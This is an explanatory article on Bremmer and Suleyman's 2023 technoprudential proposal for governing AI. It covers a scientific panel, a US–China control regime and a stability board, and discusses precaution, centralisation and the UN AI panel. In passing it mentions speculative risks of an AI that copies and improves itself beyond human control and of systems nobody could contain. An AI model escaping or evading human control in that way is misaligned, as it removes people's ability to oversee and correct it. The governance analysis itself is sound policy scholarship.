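# The technoprudential proposal for governing AI: a scientific panel, a US–China channel and a stability board

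## What the 2023 essay proposed

Technoprudentialism is a proposal for governing artificial intelligence (AI) in roughly the way that financial authorities guard against system-wide crises. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman put it forward in their essay *The AI Power Paradox*, which *Foreign Affairs* published online on 16 August 2023 and in its September/October print issue. They wanted governments to set up at least three overlapping international regimes: a scientific panel, an arms-control arrangement centred on the United States and China, and a board to watch for AI-driven crises and respond to them. AI companies would take part alongside states.

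Bremmer headed, and still heads, the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group and GZERO Media. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory now owned by Google, and in 2023 he ran Inflection AI, which developed large language models. He therefore led the kind of company that the proposal would both regulate and include in governing AI. He moved to Microsoft in 2024, and a later reorganisation there left him to concentrate on building models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*.

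Governments had already begun to act on AI when the essay came out. The G7 opened a forum on AI governance in May 2023, the European Parliament passed a draft of the EU's AI Act in June, and in July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global watchdog. Seven leading developers, including Inflection, had also made voluntary safety pledges. Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed the pledges but thought them no substitute for binding law. They expected the EU's act to come too late, since it would not apply in full until 2026, and they thought Britain's voluntary approach lacked enforcement power. Neither the EU nor Britain was trying to govern AI globally, which Bremmer and Suleyman thought was the only way to govern it successfully.

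### The AI power paradox

The essay argues that the features of AI that make rules necessary also make those rules harder to write, and that the difficulty grows as the technology improves. It calls this problem the "AI power paradox".

The authors began with the speed of AI development. In 2018, OpenAI's first large language model, GPT-1, had 117 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Five years later, observers believed that GPT-4 had more than a trillion. The authors also reported that the computation used for the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years. They were rounding up, since their figure for the whole decade, a five-billion-fold increase, works out at a little over ninefold a year. New abilities had come with this growth, including some that few people had predicted. The EU had needed a decade or more to produce its main laws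 on data and online platforms, and a legislature working at that pace would be writing rules for models long out of use.

A leading AI model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet in March 2023, within days of its debut. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, developers of freely available models had matched its performance with systems less than one-sixtieth of the size, and Bremmer and Suleyman expected the same to happen to later models within two or three years of release. This weakens the most obvious control governments have, which is to restrict the advanced chips needed for training, as the Biden administration was doing with exports to China. A trained model runs on far fewer chips and can spread anyway. Regulation in some countries would then be of little use if others had none, because a single dangerous model could do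 worldwide damage from wherever it escaped.

AI is also "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A system that drives a car can drive a tank, and a program that diagnoses diseases might help someone create a new one. Treaties on chemical or nuclear weapons can at least specify what they control, but most AI companies are trying to sell general-purpose systems, so there is no clear class of weapons for a treaty to cover.

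Bremmer and Suleyman thought incentives made these problems worse. In their view, Washington and Beijing both saw AI as a contest with one winner, and each feared the other's lead more than any risk the technology might pose to society. Either government would see a pause to assess the dangers as disarming alone. Even if both governments wanted to hold AI back, they might not be able to, because outside China a handful of companies decided what the models could do and who could use them. Those companies guarded their algorithms and computing power so closely that only they understood most of what they were building.

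The authors conceded that older technologies shared some of these traits, but argued that none combined them as AI does. The worst failures of cars and aircraft are individual accidents, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, whereas AI is cheap to copy and its harms have no obvious upper limit.

The 2023 essay largely set aside the question of which harms matter most. It named misinformation as a near-term threat, autonomous warfare as a plausible medium-term threat, and, as a more distant and admittedly speculative one, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that outperforms people at any task) that improves and copies itself beyond human control. In *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, a summary of the essay published by GZERO Media, Bremmer wrote that he worried most about people misusing powerful and widely available tools. He added that the disagreement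 among experts hardly affected the case for acting, because governments should prepare for the worst when so little is known about what AI might do.

Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a one-page brief from the same body of work, uses "power paradox" more loosely than the essay, to describe a technology too powerful to govern easily and too beneficial to ban reflexively. That dilemma is about what AI policy should aim for, whereas the institutional proposals address the essay's paradox, which is about whether governments can achieve those aims.

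### The technopolar order

The step about companies rests on an idea Bremmer had been developing since 2021. In a "technopolar" order, technology companies hold powers once reserved for states. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* retells one of his early examples. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, five technology companies acted without orders from any government. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used to organise.

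Private firms have swayed politics for centuries, and Bremmer cited the East India Company and Exxon as examples. He thought today's technology companies were different because they create the digital spaces whose rules they write, whereas the older firms worked in physical territory and through governments. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) adds that these companies also gain power by supplying a growing share of the infrastructure that governments depend on, from cloud services to payment systems.

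The idea allows for states to have power over technology companies. Bremmer pointed out in his 2021 summary that data centres and employees are in some state's territory and subject to its laws, so governments can exert control if they choose to. China was the exception, since its government had integrated its technology companies into the state. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology discussed AI with both authors at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. She thought that people sometimes overstate this integration, though she agreed that the balance of power in China tilts much further towards the state.

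Bremmer has since revised his account. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, written three and a half years after he first set out the idea, he cited Elon Musk as a pure example of technopolar power. Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online through its Starlink satellites in 2022, and he later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone strike on Russian naval forces. But governments had also pushed back with export bans and industrial policy, and some American technology leaders had moved from trying to escape the state to trying to capture it. Bremmer now described a hybrid world with two poles: the United States, where a few companies and their leaders shape public policy, and China, where companies serve the Communist Party.

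In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman argued that an agreement among states alone would fail because it would leave out the people who make the decisions about AI. They proposed that companies attend the summits and sign the agreements, but without the rights of states, which would keep a final veto.

### The model from finance

The other half of the word "technoprudentialism" comes from bank supervision. Prudential rules require a bank to run itself safely, for instance by holding enough capital to absorb losses. *Microprudential* regulation covers each firm, while *macroprudential* regulation aims to keep the whole financial system stable. Regulators use both because the system can collapse even when each bank is careful.

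Shortly after the crash of 2007–08, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) explained in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* how prudent decisions by individual banks can together deepen a crash. A bank acts prudently when it sells an asset that has become riskier. But if many banks sell at once, the price collapses, which weakens every bank that still holds the asset and forces further sales. They called the assumption that safe banks add up to a safe system a "fallacy of composition". One of their remedies was to make banks set aside extra capital during booms, when risks look small, and release it when prices fall.

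The danger in this example is systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads and damages the whole system. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Bank for International Settlements, gives a narrower official definition: the risk of widespread disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and has serious consequences for the real economy. Macroprudential policy uses mainly prudential tools to limit that risk. The paper distinguishes vulnerabilities that build up over time, such as excessive lending in a boom, from those that lie in the connections between firms at a given moment.

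Bremmer and Suleyman applied this mandate to AI, writing that any global framework should aim to "identify and mitigate risks to global stability without choking off AI innovation". They called this approach technoprudentialism and compared it to the work of the same three institutions, which try to protect financial stability without sacrificing economic growth. The comparison is about purpose, and the essay does not work out in detail an AI counterpart to a capital requirement.

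Eurasia Group's brief narrowed the definition to dealing with "systemic" risks before they occur. It also argued that macroprudential governance operates largely above ordinary politics and geopolitics, because everyone recognises that financial stability is too important a public good to politicise. Technoprudential governance was meant to gain the same standing for AI.

### Three regimes, as a minimum

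The essay proposed that AI governance should be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. These five principles were to guide three new regimes, each with its own mandate and participants, and each inspired by an existing institution or practice.

The first is a scientific body that would establish facts, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-linked body that assesses published climate research for governments. Bremmer and Suleyman thought that policymakers could do little while they disagreed on what AI was or how far its harms might reach. The new panel would regularly evaluate the state of AI, assess its risks and likely effects, outline scenarios and consider technical policy options. It would need global standing and independence from scientific and geopolitical pressure. Its reports would inform AI negotiations, as the IPCC's inform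 climate talks. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) named it the Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence and proposed that the United Nations convene it.

The second regime would restrain the race between the major AI powers and stop dangerous systems from spreading. It draws on Cold War arms control, in which rival states agreed to limits and to ways of checking them. Washington and Beijing would look for areas of common interest, possibly with guardrails that a third party would propose and police. The essay considered the likeliest area to be slowing the spread of systems that could threaten the authority of states, since neither government wants those in other hands. Monitoring and verification would apply to the most important physical inputs, above all advanced chips and data centres, which are easier to count than finished models. The essay did call the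 nuclear comparison out of date, but it objected mainly to the idea that governments could contain finished models the way they contain warheads. Eurasia Group's brief also put the two countries' largest technology companies among the founders of this regime, which the essay did not mention.

The third body would respond to threats that got past the other two. Because AI was already widely dispersed, Bremmer and Suleyman expected criminals, state-backed groups and lone individuals to use it as a weapon. They named the body the Geotechnology Stability Board, after the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and through which national financial authorities assess system-wide weaknesses and coordinate their responses. The new board would pool expertise from national regulators and international standard-setters, try to prevent AI-related crises, and limit the spread of any that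 occurred. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial authorities pay special attention to "systemically important" banks, whose failure could bring down others. It would also be responsible for open-weight models (which Bremmer and Suleyman called "open-source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run.

*The AI power paradox* treated its three regimes as a minimum and listed other tools that AI would need within a few years: licensing requirements, safety-testing protocols, procedures for registering and approving products, and "know your customer" standards, which in banking require a firm to check who its customers are. It did not say which institution should run any of these. It said that each of the three regimes would need the support of all the major AI players, and acknowledged that the political will was missing and that few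 powerful groups favoured containing AI.

Eurasia Group published the essay on a page called *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023), alongside short briefs on the principles, the regimes, technopolarity and technoprudentialism. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), a December article by the same authors in the IMF's magazine Finance & Development, restates the paradox and the five principles but does not describe the three regimes. It argues that good policy will depend on good institutions, but that countries must first agree on how to think about AI, and it offers the principles as a start. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (July 2026), Bremmer again used the essay's two main comparisons, nuclear weapons and financial crises, to present AI as a problem that no country or company can manage alone.

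## The principles and the case against a single agency

One of Bremmer and Suleyman's five principles, inclusiveness, would bring AI companies into rule-making, which raises questions about who ends up writing the rules. The other four (precaution, agility, impermeability and targeting) describe what the rules should be like. Bremmer and Suleyman also start from these four when they argue against a single world agency, though not all four support that argument.

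### What the four principles ask for

The first principle is precaution, which holds that governments should prevent AI's harms before they occur because nobody knows how large some of them might be or whether anyone could reverse them. In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman also argued for acting early because AI could weaken democracy in some countries and so make it harder for them to pass rules later.

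Precaution shifts the burden of proof to the developer and owner of a system, who would have to show that it is safe "above some reasonable threshold". Under most existing rules, a regulator has to find a problem before it can act. The proposal rejects both the tightest possible controls, which would forfeit AI's benefits, and complete freedom, but it never specifies the threshold. A lenient threshold would let nearly every product through, while a strict one could amount to a ban on the most capable models. A usable threshold would have to specify the harm, the level of risk that people will accept, and the evidence that counts as proof.

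Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Wasil and colleagues, recommends "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below levels fixed in advance. Reactor operators can support such a case with decades of records of component failures, but AI developers had much less evidence to draw on. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a survey of possible international bodies, how little research existed on the risks of advanced systems. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body, still listed risk thresholds as an early topic for governments to discuss.

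Agility means the rules should change as the technology does. In their later article for the IMF's magazine, F&D, Bremmer and Suleyman warned against tying regulators to inflexible regimes.

Targeting means matching the tool to the risk. The best place to intervene is sometimes where a company collects data and sometimes where a manufacturer sells advanced chips. Disinformation needs different tools from a self-improving AGI. AI makes some existing harms worse, such as privacy violations, and would create entirely new ones. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted regulators to keep an up-to-date taxonomy of AI's possible effects and use it to decide where voluntary guidance would be enough and where strict enforcement was needed. This would require auditors with direct access to the leading models, because outsiders can't sort the risks well.

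Those boundaries are hard to draw. Ho and colleagues pointed out that billions of people already use AI every day, so an international body has to decide which systems to leave alone. The answer keeps changing, because a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available.

The most demanding principle is impermeability, which would require the rules to cover the whole world and the whole supply chain, from making chips and collecting data to training and using models. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI safety "is determined by the lowest common denominator", whereas with climate change every country's emission cuts add to the total, so partial success still helps.

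They wanted joining to be easy and leaving to be hard, but did not say what would make it hard. Ho and colleagues suggested that members could make access to advanced AI or computing power conditional on taking part. Members could also refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries not certified by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air safety standards.

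### Where precaution and agility conflict

Precaution and agility do not always conflict, since a regulator that quickly tightens a rule in response to a new danger is following both principles. They conflict over approvals, because a developer needs time and a fixed standard to prove that a system is safe. If the regulator keeps revising the standard, the developer cannot know what to show, but if it leaves the standard alone, the tests become outdated as models advance.

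Suppose a review takes nine months and a company has a new model ready every six. Either the company waits and the review sets the pace of development, or it releases the model first and the burden of proof means little. Bremmer and Suleyman did not say which they would prefer. Their insistence on preventing harm suggests they would want the company to wait, but their complaints about slow institutions suggest they would dislike letting reviews set the pace.

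The principles also differ in how they treat mistakes. An agile regulator tries a rule, watches what happens and corrects it, but precaution is meant for harms that nobody can correct afterwards. Targeting might resolve this conflict by reserving slow, strict approval for systems that could do irreversible damage and letting regulators experiment with the rest. But that requires the taxonomy of risks, which the proposal leaves to others.

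Another partial solution is to fix the acceptable level of risk and let the tests change. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) lists several ways to keep rules current, including regulation by broad principle, periodic renegotiation, and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless governments renew it. Sunset clauses fit awkwardly with precaution, though, because a failure to agree on renewal would remove the protection.

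Agility also becomes harder as coverage widens. One country can revise a safety test in weeks if its law allows, but if a hundred countries have to make the same change, the slowest leaves a gap that violates the principle of impermeability.

### The argument against one agency

The case against a single agency is implicit in two of the essay's claims. The first is that AI's risks differ in kind, so one tool cannot deal with all of them. The second is that nuclear-style control fails for a technology that is easy to copy and in private hands.

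Bremmer and Suleyman listed the UN Secretary-General's call for a global AI watchdog among the signs that policymakers were starting to pay attention, but did not examine it. The proposal was looser than the word "watchdog" suggests. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity. He named as possible models ICAO, the IPCC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. The new entity would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and run whatever monitoring they agreed on.

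Guterres also conceded many of the objections that Bremmer and Suleyman would raise a month later. He told the Security Council that powerful models were already available to the public, that AI tools could cross borders leaving very little trace, and that the private sector's leading role had few parallels in other strategic technologies. He still supported a UN body, and one of his three models for it, the climate panel, is the model Bremmer and Suleyman chose for their own first regime. Their argument is therefore a reason not to copy the IAEA, but it does not refute Guterres's broader proposal.

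The essay says that a single governance *tool* is not sufficient to deal with different kinds of risk. In F&D four months later, this became the claim that a single governance *regime* is insufficient. The second claim does not follow from the first, because one agency can use many tools. The IAEA, for example, both inspects nuclear sites and helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Cihon and colleagues had already considered a similar objection, that AI is too varied a collection of technologies to regulate coherently. They found it important but not entirely convincing, since governments run energy and environment ministries even though those subjects also lack clear boundaries.

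A better reason for separate bodies is that their work calls for different participants, which the essay touches on when it gives its regimes "different mandates, levers, and participants". Scientists who assess evidence need some distance from governments with an interest in the answer, and Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between the two. A bargain between Washington and Beijing depends on those two governments, and would probably not gain from including every other UN member. A single agency could put the panel and the negotiations in separate departments, but a quarrel between its two most powerful members could hold up the scientists' budget as well as the negotiations.

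The nuclear claim is right about finished models. Hatz found that researchers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" tend to stress its limitations. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than international bodies respond, and private companies do much of the development. Governments agree less about AI's risks than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules.

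But some works in Hatz's review offer a partial reply. Baker (2023) argued that verification could become manageable, about as difficult as in nuclear arms control, if inspectors focused on hardware such as chips and developed their methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024) made a similar case for controlling compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They also acknowledged that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of a trained model that anyone can copy.

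Nuclear methods may therefore work until a developer finishes training a model, and much less well afterwards. Bremmer and Suleyman accepted the first point when they gave their US–China regime the job of monitoring chips and data centres. But the limits on what anyone can control do not determine how many institutions should do the controlling, since a single agency could count chips just as well as a separate one.

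The United Nations expert body that Guterres announced in the same speech later drew a similar contrast with nuclear weapons in its final report. It did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being, preferring a network of lighter institutions. It named circumstances that might change the answer, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could contain, or the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. But it also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, which is a precautionary reason to build the stronger institution before those circumstances arise.

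### What earlier institutions suggest

Cihon and colleagues examined the record of international institutions in other fields, which helps show how long that would take and whether it would be wise. They defined centralisation as the degree to which one global body coordinates, oversees or regulates an area of policy. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of agreements.

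The first advantage of a central body is political power. The WTO has so much of it that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without a body that has such power, institutions can work against one another for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of the chemicals it was phasing out. Hydrofluorocarbons turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment. Three AI bodies could also work against one another if, for example, the scientific panel wanted to publish findings that the two governments in the arms-control regime wanted to keep secret.

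A central body is also easier for poorer states and civil society groups to take part in, since they cannot send people to every meeting when there are several bodies. Separate bodies also have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

However, large institutions are slow to create. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26% after eight months of talks. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to produce a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected negotiations over AI to be especially difficult, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and private companies know more about the technology than governments do.

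Central bodies can also be brittle, whereas a fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. If a central agency failed in public, it might discredit later, better attempts, and a useless agency that survived could block them. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful interests can afford to send representatives to every meeting of a fragmented system.

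These considerations give Bremmer and Suleyman some support. Their three bodies would have narrower mandates than a world AI agency, and if one failed, the others could continue. But Bremmer and Suleyman also say that every regime must operate universally and have the backing of all the major AI players. Three bodies that each need worldwide agreement could take as long to set up as one, unless some of them can do without a treaty.

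Cihon and colleagues also described a dilemma between breadth and depth, since agreements seldom have both many members and strict rules. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate, and the United States later withdrew anyway. The study concluded that a central AI body would probably have to either restrict its membership or weaken its rules. This is probably the most serious problem for the essay, because impermeability requires every country to join and the rules to have no loopholes. Dividing the work among three bodies does not remove the dilemma, and helps only where one of them can start with a few important members, as the US–China regime could.

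The effect of forum shopping, in which states or companies take an issue to whichever body suits them, is less clear. Developed countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade conference to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also left a stalled forum, and they secured the Ottawa Treaty. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their regimes to overlap, which would leave some room for both kinds of forum shopping.

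Loosely connected institutions sometimes organise themselves. The WTO grew out of an earlier tariff agreement and many regional and bilateral treaties, but this took decades. Cihon and colleagues therefore gave no general verdict on centralisation. They thought a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, while a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they advised governments to watch whether AI institutions contradicted one another, cooperated, and filled gaps on their own.

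Bremmer and Suleyman's design depends on institutions specialising, but having many institutions has not so far led them to do so. AI now has a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single head. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a 2025 study that coded more than a hundred of these institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with only a weak division of labour. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a later book by Maas, describes the international response as still fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding.

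### How hard it is to leave no gaps

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how demanding impermeability is. Suppose that 100 jurisdictions must each stop a dangerous model from leaking, and that each has an independent 99% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model would therefore leak somewhere in most years, even though every jurisdiction does very well by ordinary standards.

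To raise the overall chance of a year without a leak to 95%, each jurisdiction would have to cut its failure rate from one in 100 to about one in 2,000. Even then, the chance of going ten years without a leak would be only about 60%.

Unequal performance lowers the overall chance of success. If one jurisdiction succeeds only 80% of the time, the overall chance cannot exceed 80%, however careful the other 99 are. The 37% figure also assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster, perhaps because many countries rely on the same flawed security software, the chance that nobody fails is higher, but a bad year brings many leaks at once.

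The number of jurisdictions matters most. If a dangerous model could leak from five places and each has a 99% chance of preventing it, the chance of preventing any leak is about 95%. This is a strong argument for starting with the few countries that host the leading developers, as the US–China regime would. But the advantage may not last. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after four years, and many more places could produce the same model.

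It is unclear whether three loosely joined bodies could meet the demand. The scientific panel could tell governments which models to worry about, but it would have no power to stop a leak. The US–China regime would cover the most important sources for a while, and the stability board would respond to whatever got through. If the board contained 19 of every 20 leaks, 100 jurisdictions that each had a 99% success rate would reach an overall success rate of 95% without improving. Containing that many would be difficult if, as Bremmer and Suleyman believe, governments can do little to stop a trained model from spreading. The board's proposed power to order the removal of dangerous models would not obviously solve this problem.

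The design also gives none of the three bodies clear responsibility for the everyday work of prevention, such as checking that every jurisdiction secures its models. Licensing and safety tests might do this, but the design doesn't assign them to any particular institution. A single agency with inspectors could at least take responsibility for the work, although it would have just as little room for error.

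Supporters of decentralised governance would question the need for a single point of control. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries, in which governments, private actors and civil society managed shared resources through many overlapping arrangements. This may well be the better approach for most AI policy. But a fishery can survive some cheating, and a system that tolerates a few cheats would not be enough if a single dangerous AI model could cause a disaster.

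Much depends on whether a single leak would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Some leaked models will do limited harm, and Llama-1 leaked in 2023 without the catastrophe that impermeability is supposed to prevent. Bremmer and Suleyman wavered between asking for governance that is "as impermeable as possible" and governance that is "watertight everywhere". Their three bodies could plausibly make governance as impermeable as possible by reducing the number of sources and limiting the damage, but no proposed institution looks able to make it watertight.

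### Two replies to the essay

Marc Rotenberg, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected in a letter to *Foreign Affairs* that the essay ignores existing agreements. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Bremmer and Suleyman discussed the EU's AI Act, the G7 process, Britain's approach and the companies' voluntary pledges, and explained why they found some of these inadequate.

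Rotenberg still has a point, because the essay leaves out both the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Guterres had told the Security Council that the UNESCO text was one of the "entry points" for further work, along with guiding principles on autonomous weapons from 2018–2019. Since the essay calls for "starting from scratch", it should explain why governments cannot build on what they have already accepted, especially when new institutions take so long to create.

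The best available reply is that those agreements lack the principle the authors most wanted, precaution. *Beyond the Paradox*, which the British global governance charity One World Trust wrote in response to the essay, observes that precaution is often missing from major sets of AI principles, including the OECD and UNESCO texts. Neither text makes a developer prove that a system is safe before releasing it. That justifies new rules, but not necessarily new institutions, since the members of an existing body could add the duty.

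The One World Trust was more sympathetic than Rotenberg. It endorsed all five principles and thought the three regimes deserved serious consideration. It accepted that developers should carry the burden of proof even if the cost of proving safety favours the largest companies. It mainly objected that the essay demands governance without gaps but does not make clear how to achieve it. The Trust wanted an overarching convention to set common objectives, lay down commitments and establish the institutions, and it cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a precedent.

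Bremmer and Suleyman could answer that a convention would be slow and might fix its rules too early, which agility is meant to avoid. The United Nations report lends this some support by citing the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, as institutions that manage financial risks without a treaty. But a convention could state only the common aims and leave detailed rules to protocols that governments revise separately. This is close to the modular framework organisation that Cihon and colleagues thought might be desirable, and it would make someone responsible for noticing problems that none of the three bodies covers.

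The One World Trust noted that too many treaties are weakly enforced and suggested exploring a world federal government, which it admitted was a distant prospect. Existing bodies use less ambitious methods. States that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations damage their reputations, and many countries outside it follow its standards because they see an advantage in it. ICAO's standards are backed by market access. These methods work best on countries that want something from the other members.

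The Trust's last objection concerns countries that may not cooperate. It called Russia a significant actor with formidable technical capabilities and a record of using technology for political purposes, and it extended the point to North Korea. The essay mentions neither country. One possible reply is that chip controls do not require every buyer's consent, so suppliers could limit what Russia and North Korea can train. This would not stop either government from stealing a finished model or downloading an open one.

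## The scientific panel: the climate model and the AI panels built since

Governments have come closer to building the scientific panel than any other part of the 2023 proposal. The United Nations appointed one in February 2026, and another group of experts, which Britain convened after hosting an AI summit in November 2023, has published assessments since May 2024. The biggest difference between these two panels and the IPCC is how much say governments have over the text.

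### How the IPCC makes a report

Governments control the beginning and end of an IPCC assessment. Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, who have worked on IPCC reports, describe the procedure in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of case studies on institutions that might serve as models for governing AI.

Work on an IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting. Member governments and the IPCC's Bureau (34 scientists elected by member countries) nominate experts to draw up an outline, which governments then approve. The IPCC then calls for authors, again mostly through governments. Authors need expertise in the outline's topics, but the IPCC increasingly also looks for a balance of gender, region and discipline. Each chapter has two or three coordinating lead authors, 10 to 20 lead authors, and two review editors who make sure the authors deal with the comments they receive.

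The authors meet about four times, usually for a week. Roughly halfway through, they open a first draft to other scientists, and almost anyone with some expertise can apply to review it. They rewrite the chapters and send a second draft to governments for comment. After another revision, a smaller group of authors writes the Summary for Policymakers, which runs to 35–50 pages and gets most of the attention from politicians and the press. Government delegates approve this summary sentence by sentence in a plenary session. Each country has one vote, but by tradition the delegates work by consensus, so a determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. Throughout, the authors attach statements of confidence and likelihood to their conclusions.

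The IPCC's sixth round of reports ran from 2015 to 2023. The volume on the impacts of climate change alone cites 34,000 articles, and its authors responded to 62,000 review comments. The whole set came to more than 10,000 pages, compared with about 1,000 for the first set in 1990. A secretariat of 14 people supports this work, and the annual budget is about $8.5 million. The budget is so small because the IPCC does not pay its authors, most of whom write in their spare time. Liverman and Sokona list burn-out among the IPCC's main problems.

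Government approval causes other problems. Delegates tone down conclusions, and scientists sometimes censor themselves in advance. Some governments object to any discussion of equity, which they regard as a matter of values rather than science. The IPCC also avoids assigning responsibility to particular countries or companies, so it reports emissions by sector and omits individual oil firms.

But government approval also gives the IPCC much of its authority. A government that has agreed to every sentence of the summary cannot easily dispute the science once climate negotiations begin. According to Liverman and Sokona, the IPCC became an intergovernmental body in 1988 partly because countries such as the United States wanted some control over the assessments.

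The 2023 design did not address this trade-off. Eurasia Group's brief called for a "geopolitically independent" body like the IPCC, but the IPCC is independent only in the middle stage of its process, when scientists assess the evidence. A panel that skipped government approval would be more independent, but governments could ignore it more easily.

### What changes when the subject is AI

An IPCC assessment report takes up to four years to prepare. If an AI panel on the same timetable had outlined its report in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, it would have published the report in 2026.

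The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. If that trend held for four years, the length would grow about 116-fold at the slower rate and about 4,000-fold at the faster one, though few people would trust an extrapolation that long. Even if the report were annual, task lengths would grow between three and eight times between editions.

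Reporting more often leaves less time for review. Tony Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC's long cycles allow its reports to stand up to scientific scrutiny. Nobody can process tens of thousands of review comments in a few months. An AI panel could save time by covering fewer topics, since much of the length of IPCC reports comes from trying to cover everything. Liverman and Sokona report many calls for the IPCC itself to publish shorter reports and more frequent updates, but two rounds of outside review take months even for a shorter report.

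A harder problem is that companies hold much of the evidence. AI researchers often need a developer's permission to examine a model properly, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without asking an oil company. The private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to figures that the UN panel cites. The panel says that developers know things about their systems that nobody else can see, that they largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

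The IPCC relies as far as possible on peer-reviewed literature. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that an AI panel with the same rule would exclude the most current information, which companies hold. Liverman and Sokona ask how an assessment could draw on private and military knowledge without creating conflicts of interest or security risks, but they do not answer the question.

One answer is to accept what developers publish about their own models, which makes the panel depend on the companies it is assessing. Another is to give the panel a right of access. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the UN panel, tasks the panel with synthesising and analysing "existing research" but gives it no power to demand anything from a company. As one would expect under those terms, the panel's reference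 list includes safety frameworks by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a technical report by Anthropic on one of its own models, and a great many papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

Auditors with direct access to the leading models, as Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, could fill part of this gap. If they published their findings in a comparable form, a panel could assess them like any other literature. The panel would still have to single out companies, which the IPCC usually avoids. A few firms build the most capable systems, and a finding about "the AI sector" would do little to help a government that needs to know whether a particular model is dangerous.

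The IPCC is also tied to a treaty. Its first report, in 1990, played a key part in creating the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change two years later. Since then the convention's members have asked the IPCC for specific work. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, for example, they requested a study of what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC published it in 2018 and concluded that the world would need to halve emissions by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050 to have a good chance of staying within that limit. Governments, cities and companies have cited those dates in their pledges ever since. An IPCC task force also develops the methods countries use to count their emissions when they report to the convention.

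AI has no such treaty. The UN panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days that ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The participants have no obligations that they could tighten in response to the panel's findings.

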